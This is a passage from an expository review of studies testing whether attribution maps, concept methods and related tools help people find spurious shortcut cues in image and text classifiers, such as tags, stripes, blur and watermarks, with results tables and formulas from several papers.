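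That explanation is plausible, but the correlation rests on only three problems, which also differed in other ways. The wolf classifier followed one simple rule, whereas the fox network may have made its mistakes for many unrelated reasons, in which case no explanation could have taught people to predict them from 15 examples. A stronger test would use the same network and pictures throughout but tell only one group of participants which property mattered.

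### Colour and shape on an invented animal

To test that kind of knowledge directly, researchers need pictures in which they control every property. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) used software called Two4Two, which draws two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each has four blocks for its spine and four for its legs. One pair of legs is mostly moved inwards on a Peeky and outwards on a Stretchy. On a scale from 0 to 1, a Peeky's leg position is at most 0.52 and a Stretchy's is at least 0.48, so positions between those values fit both.

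When leg position was ambiguous, the animal's colour gave the classifier extra information, since Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. Block shape was a weaker bias. Clear Peekies had mostly cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly round ones, but shape was random in the ambiguous range, so it gave the classifier no information beyond leg position. Both biases were on the animal. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the label.

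The software could change one attribute without altering the rest of the picture, so the team knew how much the classifier relied on each attribute. Changing the leg position reversed 41.7 percent of the classifier's predictions, the colour 7.1 percent, the block shape 3.9 percent and the background 2.6 percent. The reversals from changing the background had no consistent direction. When the team varied each attribute separately, colour explained 75 percent of the variance in the change of output, block shape 31 percent and the background less than 1 percent.

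Sixt and colleagues did not test ordinary attribution maps. They argue that attributes sharing the same place, such as colour and shape, are a direct challenge to such maps, and chose two methods that might do better. The first makes counterfactuals, altered pictures that show what would change the prediction. It uses a network that can run backwards. The forward pass turns a picture $x$ into features $z = \varphi(x)$, and the output is $w^\top z + b$. Adding a multiple of $w$ to the features and running the network in reverse gives a new picture:

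$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w)$$

The output for this picture differs from the output for the original by exactly $\alpha\,w^\top w$. A row of such pictures with increasing $\alpha$ shows the animal gradually changing into something the classifier would call a Stretchy. If the classifier uses colour, the colour should change along the row.

The second method looks for concepts automatically by splitting the activations of one layer into recurring patterns. It shows five pictures for each pattern, with the corresponding region highlighted. A third group saw a much simpler baseline, a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the classifier's output.

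The team recruited 240 people with academic degrees and kept 192 after excluding poor answers. Participants watched tutorial videos and passed comprehension tests, then marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. Random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

| Percent correct | Sorted pictures (71 people) | Counterfactuals (62) | Concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|
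| Leg position | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Animal's colour | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| Overall | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

In a first study with 50 people, 43 of whom were kept, 49 percent marked colour correctly from sorted pictures, which is no better than guessing. *Two4Two* (2021), an earlier pilot with 30 people, had similar results, with 43 percent for colour bias and 47 percent for rotation bias. By comparison, 12 of the 27 students in the wolf study named snow without a map, and they had to think of it themselves instead of choosing between two answers.

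Counterfactuals made the colour bias much easier to find, as expected of a method that shows a property changing. But overall they were not significantly better than the sorted pictures. The counterfactuals also changed the background very slightly, and some people took this as evidence that the background mattered. The comparisons for single attributes were not preregistered, so they are weaker evidence than the overall result.

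The concept group did worse than chance on every attribute. Four out of five participants wrongly thought the background mattered, so the explanations seem to have misled them rather than just leaving them uninformed. The team had predicted a poor result because highlighted regions can't separate properties that overlap. One participant described this problem, writing that the highlighted animal "could be because of color, shape or rotation."

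Other concept methods might still work, since the patterns shown to participants correlated only weakly with the classifier's output (between 0.21 and 0.34) and had a resolution of just 8 × 8 cells. But the display still consisted largely of highlighted regions, which is good reason to doubt that a method will solve the problem just because it is called concept-based.

### Adding examples to the map

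Developers of LRP give a more detailed reply in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022). They agree that an ordinary map leaves the viewer to work out what the model used. In their example, the map for an image of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, highlights the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether the colour or the shape of these features mattered.

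Concept relevance propagation, or CRP, divides the map among the network's internal channels. It first ranks the channels in a layer by their relevance to the prediction. Then it runs LRP backwards again for one channel $c$ at a time, blocking the relevance of the others:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \delta_{jc}\,\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the sum of the contributions $z_{ij}$ to channel $j$, and $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if $j$ is the chosen channel and 0 otherwise. This gives a separate map for each channel. To show what a channel responds to, the method also finds pictures in which that channel was most relevant to a prediction and displays the relevant parts.

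For the woodpecker, one channel's reference pictures all showed something red, and another's showed dark eyes. Two channels had dotted patterns, which mattered most. This is real progress toward knowing what the network used, since red objects of different shapes are decent evidence that the channel responds to colour. Nobody had to list redness or dots beforehand, but a person still had to name them, and Achtibat and colleagues say that their labels reflect their own subjective understanding of the examples.

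The examples come from existing pictures, so two properties that always occur together in the data also occur together in the examples. This weakness matters most for shortcuts. A channel that responds to the pale ears of the desert foxes might have ten reference pictures of ears that are both pale and large. Pictures from other classes could separate the two properties, but only if the channel is also useful for those classes.

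The method's best find was a more familiar sort of cue, a watermark. An ordinary map for a picture of a safe highlighted a band across the middle, where the watermark was. CRP identified the channels involved, and their reference pictures contained written characters. The researchers then looked for other classes that used one of these channels and found similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers, among others. Some were so faint that a person could easily miss them. Finding these extra classes was a discovery, but it started from a localized, readable mark that the ordinary map had already highlighted.

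To test how much the network relied on the 20 most relevant channels, the team set them to zero one after another and recorded the network's confidence in its top classes. The channels helped it recognize the safe but weren't decisive. The test doesn't quite measure whether the network needs the watermark, because one of the channels also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spiders' webs. Switching that channel off removes other useful evidence too.

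Achtibat and colleagues also ran a user study. They trained two networks, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the picture, and asked participants whether the border had affected the prediction. The study had five groups of 25 people, and each group saw explanations from one method.

| | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 72.6% |
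| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

CRP was clearly better. People who saw Integrated Gradients did hardly better than guessing, yet were the most confident in their answers. But the participants knew about the border from the start, and it is about as easy to locate and name as a cue can be. The study supports using CRP to confirm such a cue, but it didn't test whether people would discover that a network uses the wrong colour. Adebayo and colleagues separately tested concept activation vectors, another concept method, with users who had not been told of the cue.

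### Representation and reliance

Finding a concept inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. A layer may contain enough information to tell whether a picture has a timestamp even if later layers don't use that information. In *ICON Decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) point out that common concept methods test one concept at a time for whether it can be decoded from a layer. Such methods can flag a concept merely because it is correlated with the label or with another concept.

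Their alternative, ICON, considers all the candidate concepts together. *ICON decomposition* compared a clean network with one trained to rely on a microscope artifact in pictures of skin lesions. Both networks were tested on the same pictures, in which 10 percent of the melanomas had the artifact. ICON distinguished the networks, while the older methods showed only slight and inconsistent differences. In another test, ICON assigned a timestamp less than 1 percent of the importance, but the score from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations, followed the correlations in the test data. These improvements are useful to an auditor who already has a list of suspected shortcuts, which ICON still requires.

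*Representation Is Not Reliance*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, uses automated concept discovery to find visual patterns in a model trained with a shortcut and traces them through the model's layers. The patterns predict the label while the shortcut is present in the data, but become less useful when the data change. The paper then looks for the same patterns in a model trained without the shortcut. It finds that this model can still represent them, and that they become predictive again once the correlation returns to the data. So the presence of a pattern inside a model is poor evidence of a fault.

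To test whether the model relies on the patterns, they weaken the image regions that carry them and observe a change in what the model's predictions depend on. This is more convincing than decoding alone. But the shortcuts they identify are localized visual regions, and comparing biased with unbiased training requires a benchmark whose shortcut someone already understands well enough to control. An auditor with a single model and no such benchmark would have less evidence.

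Editing a region inside the network can also give a false negative. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compare each picture with a version from which they have removed a cue, such as the background behind a bird. At layer $l$, they replace the activations at the cue's location with those from the cue-free version. If $z$ is the score for the original picture, $z^{\setminus q}$ the score without the cue and $z_l$ the score after the replacement, the share of the cue's effect that the replacement removes is

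$$W_l = \frac{z - z_l}{z - z^{\setminus q}}$$

Suppose the score is 5 with the cue and 3 without it. If replacing the activations at an early layer lowers the score to 3.2, $W_l$ is 0.9, and if the same replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 4.8, $W_l$ is 0.1. Wang and Lu found this kind of decline with depth. The cue's influence first spread beyond its original location, and at deeper layers, edits at that location no longer removed it. Someone who tested only a late layer might conclude that the model had never relied on the cue, so the edit must be made at an early layer or, better, in the picture itself.

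Hiding or weakening a region is the wrong test for many cues on the object, because it doesn't show which property of the region the classifier uses. Hiding the desert fox's ears, or weakening them, lowers the score whether the classifier uses their size or their brightness. To find out which, an investigator has to change the brightness and keep the size the same, as the Two4Two software can do with its invented animals.

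## Tags, stripes and blur hidden from the investigator

Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts to test directly whether attribution maps, or other tools for explaining a trained model, would lead an investigator to a shortcut she did not know about. They imagine an engineer checking a finished network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag, but nobody has told her so.

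### Three planted cues

The team trained networks on three tasks: sorting 12,282 hand X-rays into five age groups, grading arthritis in 5,778 knee X-rays, and recognizing ten breeds of dog in photographs. In each experiment they added a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background to the training images of only one class. On the hand X-rays, the cue marked the age group just before puberty.

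They then checked whether each network relied on the cue. If $f(x)$ is the class that the network predicts for image $x$, and $x^{+c}$ is the same image with the cue added, the spurious score for the cue's class $j$ is

$$SC = P\big[f(x^{+c}) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\big]$$

Suppose a network assigns 200 untagged X-rays to age groups other than the one before puberty. If adding the tag moves 180 of them to the group before puberty, the network's score is 0.9. The experiment compared only networks scoring above 0.85 with networks scoring below 0.1, so it covers only the extremes. A network scoring 0.4 would still worry a hospital, but its maps would presumably show less evidence that it relies on the tag.

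The attribution methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, which is closely related to deconvolution. The team compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They call values of 0.2 to 0.4 weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high.

They made four comparisons:

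| Measure | Map | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Relying network, image with the cue | Ideal map that highlights only the cue |
| Unknown cue | Relying network, image without the cue | Normal network, same image |
| False alarm | Normal network, image with the cue | Relying network, same image |
| False alarm, ideal | Normal network, image with the cue | Ideal map that highlights only the cue |

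A good method should score high on the known-cue measure and low on the others. The unknown-cue measure represents the case where none of the engineer's images has a tag.

### Results for the tag and the blur

These are the averages for the hand X-rays:

| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
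| Tag, unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm, ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known cue | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown cue | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when it was in the picture and the network relied on it. The results for stripes were similar. But the maps also highlighted the tag for normal networks, and the similarity of these maps to the ideal map was above 0.4 on all three tasks. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the ideal map slightly better for normal networks (0.76) than for networks that relied on the tag (0.71). The maps probably highlighted the tag because it is visually prominent, which Clark and colleagues later found to drive attribution to watermarks.

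Guided Backpropagation came closest to the ideal map for the tag, but it also had the highest false-alarm scores on the hand X-rays. An engineer who chose it for its success with known tags would probably also see tags highlighted for networks that don't rely on them.

The methods did badly on blur, with known-cue scores of 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks, even though adding it changed the networks' predictions. The blur was localized, as were the other two cues, so a lack of location does not explain the low scores. Adebayo and colleagues attribute them to the blur being hard to see. Zhou and colleagues tested maps on five kinds of image edit and also found the maps ineffective for cues that are hard to see.

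A low score on the known-cue measure means that the maps did not match the blurred area. It can't be explained by a reader overlooking the blur, because no person takes part in the measure. Blurring removes edges and contrast, so the maps may assign the blurred area little attribution even if the network relies on it heavily. The background is also much larger than a tag, which could lower the score because a patchy map would match such a large area poorly.

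The paper's appendix casts some doubt on whether the maps missed the blurred area. It reports another set of figures for blurred hand X-rays, ranging from 0.49 to 0.92, under a label that seems to denote the same comparison with the ideal map. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. If the higher figures are right, the maps did highlight the background, and the difficulty would be recognizing the blur there.

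### Two other tools

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two alternatives to attribution maps. One of them, concept activation vectors, measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the investigator defines with example images. When the team tested for tags and stripes, the method detected reliance on them and was less prone to false alarms than the maps. It struggled with blur even when the team tested for it. For the hand X-rays, the team also used anatomical concepts, which were parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints. When they compared only these concepts, they found no significant difference between networks that relied on a shortcut and normal networks.

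An automatic version of this approach divides images into segments and treats the segments as candidate concepts, so nobody has to propose the tag. But the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur. Maps based on named segments have the same limitation.

The other tool, influence functions, ranks the training images by their effect on a prediction. When a network relies on the tag, more of the top-ranked training images for a tagged test image have tags. To find the tag this way, the engineer would have to choose a tagged test image and then notice what its top-ranked images have in common. A standard quality check could even reassure her, because it counts how many of the top-ranked images belong to the test image's class, and this number went up when the network relied on the cue.

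### Whether the maps contained a warning

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the unknown-cue measure that maps of untagged images do not reveal reliance on a tag. The similarity scores for Guided Backpropagation, between 0.64 and 0.75 on the three tasks, fit this conclusion. But the other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale. With these three methods, the network that relied on the tag and the normal network produced quite different maps of the same untagged images, so the measure does not rule out that the maps would warn the engineer.

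It does not show that she would get one either, because two normal networks might differ just as much. The team trained five networks of each kind from different random starting points, so they could have compared ten pairs of normal networks as a baseline, but the paper does not report that comparison.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, made this comparison on chest X-rays. They trained the same design twice on the same data and compared the two networks' maps. For SmoothGrad, the SSIM was 0.18 on images of collapsed lungs and 0.27 on images of pneumonia, lower than the 0.33 to 0.41 that Adebayo and colleagues found with the same method between networks that relied on a shortcut and normal ones. The images and networks were different, so the figures are not directly comparable. Arun and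 colleagues also acknowledge that cues such as chest tubes could have contributed to their networks' performance. Still, a SmoothGrad map that looks unfamiliar is poor evidence of a shortcut.

The baseline also depends on the method. XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions, had SSIMs of 0.64 and 0.84 in the same two tests. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compared ten training runs of each of several designs and found that LIME maps had an average pixel correlation of about 0.85. A weak similarity would be much more surprising for a method that stable.

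Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, built the baseline into their test. They trained 12 normal networks on ImageNet and computed a map from each for the same picture. Let $a$ be the average visual difference between the examined network's map and the normal ones, and $b$ the average difference between pairs of normal maps. The anomaly score is

$$A = \frac{a}{b}$$

If $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.5, the score is 1.2. A method detects a faulty network if the network's average score over 50 randomly chosen pictures is higher than every normal network's.

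Four of the faulty networks had learned from pictures with the number of the correct class printed in the bottom right corner. The proportion of such pictures ranged from 10 to 100 percent. On ordinary pictures without the number, Integrated Gradients detected all four networks, Guided Backpropagation two, and Grad-CAM one. (The network trained only on numbered pictures would have been easy to catch anyway, because its accuracy on ordinary pictures had dropped considerably.)

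So some maps contain evidence of a compact cue that is absent from the picture. But Denain and Steinhardt needed 12 normal networks to find that evidence, and the engineer has only the network she is supposed to check. They also report that the maps could look very similar. One example, which the anomaly score also missed, is a Guided Backpropagation map from a network trained with numbers on 30 percent of its pictures.

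A method that detects one hidden fault may miss another. Integrated Gradients detected only one of six networks with a backdoor, a planted pattern of pixels that triggers a wrong answer. No method detected the network trained on pictures with blurred faces. But Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether that network's maps looked more anomalous on the pictures where its behaviour differed, and the four attribution methods did fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.87. The maps may therefore be informative on the right pictures, but an auditor who didn't know about the fault would first have to find those pictures.

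### The blinded study

In the user study by Adebayo and colleagues, 200 participants evaluated dog-breed classifiers. Only some of them knew about possible spurious cues. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, while 52 said they were unfamiliar with machine learning. They saw predictions alone, as a control, or with SmoothGrad maps, concept scores or influential training images. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely"), and gave their reasons.

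These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Relying model, not told | Relying model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who did not know about the cues gave the model that relied on them a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three explanations. The paper reports these differences as statistically significant. The explanations apparently made people more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and the paper reasonably concludes that no uninformed group clearly rejected the faulty model.

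Participants who saw influential images also gave the normal model a 3, so they may have become more sceptical of everything. SmoothGrad users, by contrast, gave the normal model a 4 and the relying model a 3, which is some evidence that the maps helped them distinguish the two.

SmoothGrad's medians were the same whether or not participants knew about possible cues. The paper's claim that practitioners can identify a visible cue if they know about it beforehand therefore depends on the similarity scores for maps and the results for concept scores. Only participants who saw concept scores and had been warned about possible cues rejected the model that relied on the cue, with a median of 2. This is unsurprising if the list of concepts names the tag, since viewers have to spot it themselves in a map.

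Medians on a five-point scale are also coarse. A group with the ratings 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 has the same median as a group that all chose 3, although two people in the first group firmly rejected the model. The significance tests compare means, which the table omits. For example, uninformed SmoothGrad users and the control group both gave the normal model a median rating of 4, yet the paper marks the difference between them as significant.

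More importantly, a rating doesn't show whether anyone found the cue. People might lower their rating because a map looks messy, or keep it high because they saw the tag and thought it harmless. In the study of wolves and huskies, evaluators counted the students who mentioned snow. Adebayo and colleagues also collected participants' reasons, but the paper doesn't report how many participants named the cue, which would be the most direct measure of discovery.

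### A classifier in place of the human reader

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations may contain useful information about unknown cues even if people fail to see it. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that receives a single explanation and must decide whether the explained network relies on a planted cue.

The pictures came from two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cue was a small square in the top-left corner, a vertical stripe near the left edge, or noise added to every pixel. For each cue, the team trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30, using new pictures, so it could not succeed by memorizing particular networks.

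The method has a basis in information theory. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of maps from sound networks and $P_1$ the distribution of maps from relying ones. If half the maps come from each kind, the lowest possible average loss of a classifier, measured in bits, is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}(P_0, P_1)$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. With identical distributions the loss is a full bit, and the classifier can only guess. In practice the classifiers were not good enough for their loss to be a reliable estimate of the divergence, so the team reports accuracy instead. An accuracy of 50 percent means that the classifier found nothing useful.

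These are the results for Integrated Gradients, in percent:

| Pictures and cue | Overall | Cue's class, cue present | Other classes, cue present | Cue's class, cue absent | Other classes, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9 | 90.2 | 91.6 | 83.7 | 59.0 |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1 | 95.8 | 87.0 | 90.1 | 68.9 |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7 | 87.2 | 68.2 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| 3dshapes, square | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
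| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7 | 99.4 | 98.4 | 100 | 98.4 |

The last two columns cover the case where the engineer has no images with the cue. On dSprites, the classifier did well with clean pictures of the cue's class, where the missing square or stripe should affect a network that relies on it. Similarly, in the textbook experiment with a white marker, maps of clean pictures often highlighted the empty corner. With clean dSprites pictures of other classes, the classifier was only modestly better than chance. On 3dshapes, it was almost perfect everywhere, including on clean pictures of other classes.

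Noise is a diffuse cue that covers the whole picture, so highlighting a region of a map could not single it out. The classifier still recognized the networks that relied on noise, though on dSprites it recognized them less well than those that relied on the square or stripe. As in the experiment with brightened chest X-rays, the scores contained information about a cue that had no specific location in the image.

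Cardozo and colleagues also question the similarity measures in the earlier paper. They compared ideal maps, which highlighted exactly the right things, with pure noise. On the known-cue measure, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965, so a useless method would have looked excellent. Their classifier was right 82.3 percent of the time with the ideal maps and 51.2 percent with the noise. The test shows that a fixed scale of weak, moderate and high similarity is unreliable without a baseline for the images in question. It used very simple pictures, however, so SSIM may not be equally misleading on X-rays.

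### Why a person may miss what a classifier finds

The classifier had many labeled maps from 140 networks, and it could combine tiny differences across the whole image without anyone having to interpret them. A person inspecting maps usually has one network and no labeled examples, and looks for a highlighted spot they can name. A slight change in attribution across hundreds of pixels may be enough for the classifier to detect but go unnoticed by a person.

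Cardozo and colleagues say that the 3dshapes maps for clean pictures of unrelated classes contain no obvious sign that a person could use. This is plausible, but they did not test it with participants. Someone who had studied maps from many sound and faulty networks might learn to notice a difference.

The word "unknown" in the paper's title also needs some qualification. The classifier was trained and tested on networks with the same cue, such as a square in the top-left corner, so it learned the traces of that cue. Someone had to know about the square to train the networks that rely on it and label their maps. These tests don't show whether the classifier would recognize a network that relies on an entirely different cue, which is what the engineer cares about.

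The classifier may also have detected something other than reliance on the shortcut. The two kinds of network learned from different pictures, and training on noisy pictures, for instance, might change a network's maps in ways unrelated to the shortcut. A useful control would be to train networks with the cue added to random pictures from every class, like the balanced networks in the watermark study.

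The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cardozo and colleagues give good evidence that maps of clean images contain some information about a hidden cue, but they don't show that people can extract it, and they call for new techniques to do so. Some newer methods also use software for part of the interpretation, such as the dataset-wide test in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*. That paper describes its result as correlational evidence, so an intervention test is still necessary.

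### Later studies with people

No one appears to have repeated the blinded study in 2025 or 2026. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from three differently trained networks. They rated whether each map contained enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They did not have to find a hidden cue, and a map that inspires trust could be harmful if the network relies on such a cue.

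An investigator who doesn't know about the shortcut may do better to start with the network's errors than with attribution maps. In the experiment in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, the network that had learned the marker classified 98.0 percent of marked test pictures correctly but only 63.0 percent of clean ones. A network trained without the marker classified 86.5 percent of clean pictures correctly. An engineer with labelled clean pictures would notice that something was wrong, although she couldn't tell what from the accuracy alone.

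*Clarify* (2024) presents an interface for describing a model's mistakes in words. In its study, 26 participants without specialist training examined models trained on waterbirds and on photographs of celebrities, where hair colour has a well-known spurious correlation with gender. Some participants also found that the models consistently misclassified people with "dirty blonde" or "bleach blond" hair, groups the researchers had not known about. The participants knew to look for such faults, so they had more guidance than the uninformed group in the blinded study. But nobody had told them which hair colours to look for, and the cue they found was on the person rather than a tag in a corner.

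## Patches, styles and image edits with known answers

Most tests of attribution methods use cues that cover only part of the image, because the share of attribution on a cue is meaningless if the cue covers the whole image. The results of these tests are therefore weak evidence about diffuse cues.

### Forcing a model to use an edit

Even if every picture of one class has a watermark, a bird classifier might ignore it and go by the birds. Zhou and colleagues prevent this by making the birds uninformative. In a task with two classes, they keep each picture's label with probability $r$ and switch it to the other label otherwise. A classifier that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most

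$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

Next they edit the pictures to match the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every picture now labelled positive. At $r = 0.5$, the new labels have nothing to do with the birds, so a classifier that uses only the birds is right half the time. One that is right 95 percent of the time on 200 test pictures must be using the watermark, since guessing would almost never do so well.

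An earlier test of this kind did not change the labels. Its designers paired dogs and birds with backgrounds that perfectly predicted the animal, found that the model did well on backgrounds alone, and concluded that a correct map should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it also did well on the animals alone. They add that a dog-shaped hole in a background still shows that the missing animal is a dog.

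Reassigning the labels ensures that the model uses the edit, but it doesn't yet show which pixels a map should highlight. For that, the edit must be local. The effective region $\phi_l(x)$ of edit $l$ is the set of pixels that it changes in picture $x$, and the joint region combines the regions of all the edits in the dataset:

$$\phi_\cup(x) = \bigcup_l \phi_l(x)$$

Pixels outside the joint region contain no information about the new label at $r = 0.5$. A correct map should therefore place nearly all its attribution inside the region, so the share $\text{Attr\%}(\phi_\cup)$ should be close to 1. (Using the joint region allows for a model that relies on the absence of an edit.)

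A map of random numbers scores about the fraction of the image that the region covers. If the region covers 40 percent of the image, a perfect map scores about 60 percentage points higher than a random one.

### Five edits on bird photographs

The team collected photographs of easily confused bird species, such as two kinds of tern, and designed five edits that imitate accidents of data collection.

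| Edit | Where they applied it | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Outside a central circle | Camera motion or artistic editing |
| Darkening | Inside a central circle | Time of day or artificial light |
| Shift in hue | A stripe | Faulty conversion between colour formats |
| Noise | A stripe | Lossy compression or transmission errors |
| Watermark | Somewhere in a fixed rectangle | A photographer's or organization's mark |

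Faulty colour conversion and lossy compression would normally affect the whole picture. Confining them to a stripe made them measurable but also turned diffuse cues into localized ones.

The team trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of similar species and a random type of edit, with $r = 0.5$. For the 70 percent of networks that were more than 95 percent accurate, they scored maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and Gradient SHAP, which the paper calls SHAP. No method consistently came close to a share of 1. SHAP did best, averaging 69 percent when the region covered 40 percent of the picture. A pixel inside the region therefore got about 3.3 times as much attribution as a pixel outside it, but nearly a third of the total still fell on pixels that can't help the network.

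The maps often highlighted the watermark's region better when the watermark was present than when it was missing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark as an object and predicts "negative" by default if it finds none. They also point out that LIME can easily hide a watermark but can't easily create one.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues varied how visible each edit was while keeping its region the same. For example, they increased the watermark's font size from 7 to 15 pixels and the width of the blur from 2 to 10 pixels. Only SHAP on watermarks consistently assigned more attribution to more visible edits. This complicates Adebayo and colleagues' explanation that maps failed on blurred backgrounds because blur is hard to see. Visibility matters to a person reading the map, but within this range, making the blur stronger did not reliably help the methods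 find it.

The team also followed the networks through training. A network can exceed 50 percent accuracy only by using the edit, so the edit's share of attribution should rise with accuracy. The rise was slight or erratic for most combinations of method and edit, with SHAP on watermarks again the exception.

These networks had nothing to use but the edit, whereas a real model usually combines a shortcut with genuine evidence. To imitate that, the team raised $r$ so that the birds became informative again. There is no agreed answer to how much attribution the edit should then receive. Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values, which give a feature its average contribution to accuracy over the possible orders of adding features. With only two features, the edit $M$ and the original content $O$, the edit's value is

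$$v(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(M) - a(\varnothing) + a(M \cup O) - a(O)\big]$$

where $a$ is the accuracy with the given features. For a perfect network, $a(M)$ and $a(M \cup O)$ are 1, $a(\varnothing)$ is 0.5, and $a(O)$ is at most $r$. After scaling the two values to sum to 1, the edit's share is at least $1.5 - r$. If 80 percent of the labels are unchanged, for example, the edit should still get at least 70 percent of the attribution.

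SHAP's maps followed this pattern for watermarks, and gradient maps did so for pictures that contained the watermark. For the other edits, many maps fell outside the permitted range, including SHAP's, even though SHAP is designed to approximate Shapley values. The bound concerns accuracy over a whole dataset, while the maps explain single predictions, so a mismatch doesn't prove a map is wrong. The results at $r = 0.5$ are more damaging because they don't depend on this choice of standard.

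Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" in which developers train a model that must use a known feature, then check that their attribution method highlights it. This is sensible advice for localized artifacts, but not for a tint over the whole image.

### Informative words scattered through a text

A cue can be scattered through an input and still have definite positions, unlike a diffuse cue in an image. In a second set of experiments, Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled 12,000 beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Only the articles were informative about the label. They appeared throughout each review but made up 7.9 percent of the words, and because each had a definite position, the team could score an explanation against them.

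The first type of model used attention, a mechanism that gives each word a weight and bases the prediction on the weighted sum

$$h = \sum_i a_i h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is a list of numbers that represents word $i$ in its context, and the weights $a_i$ sum to 1. People often read the weights as a measure of each word's importance. The model was more than 97 percent accurate, so it must have used the articles, yet they received only 8.6 percent of the attention. The average over 11 training runs was 10.3 percent.

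This failure may be due less to scattering than to how the model processes each review. It processes the text in both directions before it assigns the weights, so its representation of "beer" can include the fact that the previous word was "the". When the model attends to "beer", it may therefore be using the article, but a reader has no way to know that.

The team also made reviews in which the articles in the first half matched the label and those in the second half were all changed to a randomly chosen article. In one run, the attention fell only on the informative articles, as it should. But over 11 runs, these articles received an average of 15.9 percent of the attention (standard deviation 25.7), so that run was far from typical. An auditor usually has a single trained model and can't tell which sort of run it came from.

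Rationale models did much better. In these models, a selector picks some of the words and a classifier sees only those words. Zhou and colleagues trained two versions to select between 7 and 15 percent of the words, then measured precision (the share of selected words that were articles) and recall (the share of articles that the model selected). If a review of 100 words has 8 articles and the model must select 15 words, the best possible result is 100 percent recall and 53 percent precision. All the models were nearly perfect except one, which tended to pick the first few words of a review.

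This is good evidence that scattered cues don't always escape detection. A reader who saw "the" highlighted throughout could also name the cue easily. But the team knew what they were looking for when they set up the models. The original designs favour a short, continuous passage because they penalize long selections and gaps between the selected words. Zhou and colleagues removed the gap penalty because they knew the articles weren't adjacent, and they chose selection rates close to the frequency of articles. An investigator who suspected nothing would have had little reason to do either.

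The task was also easier than explaining a finished model, because the selector and the classifier learn together and the classifier can't succeed unless the selector passes it an informative word. On the reviews with misleading articles in one half, both versions still selected almost only articles, but some were the wrong ones. The version trained by reinforcement learning selected more of the wrong ones and also missed some of the informative ones.

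### Triggers in an ImageNet network

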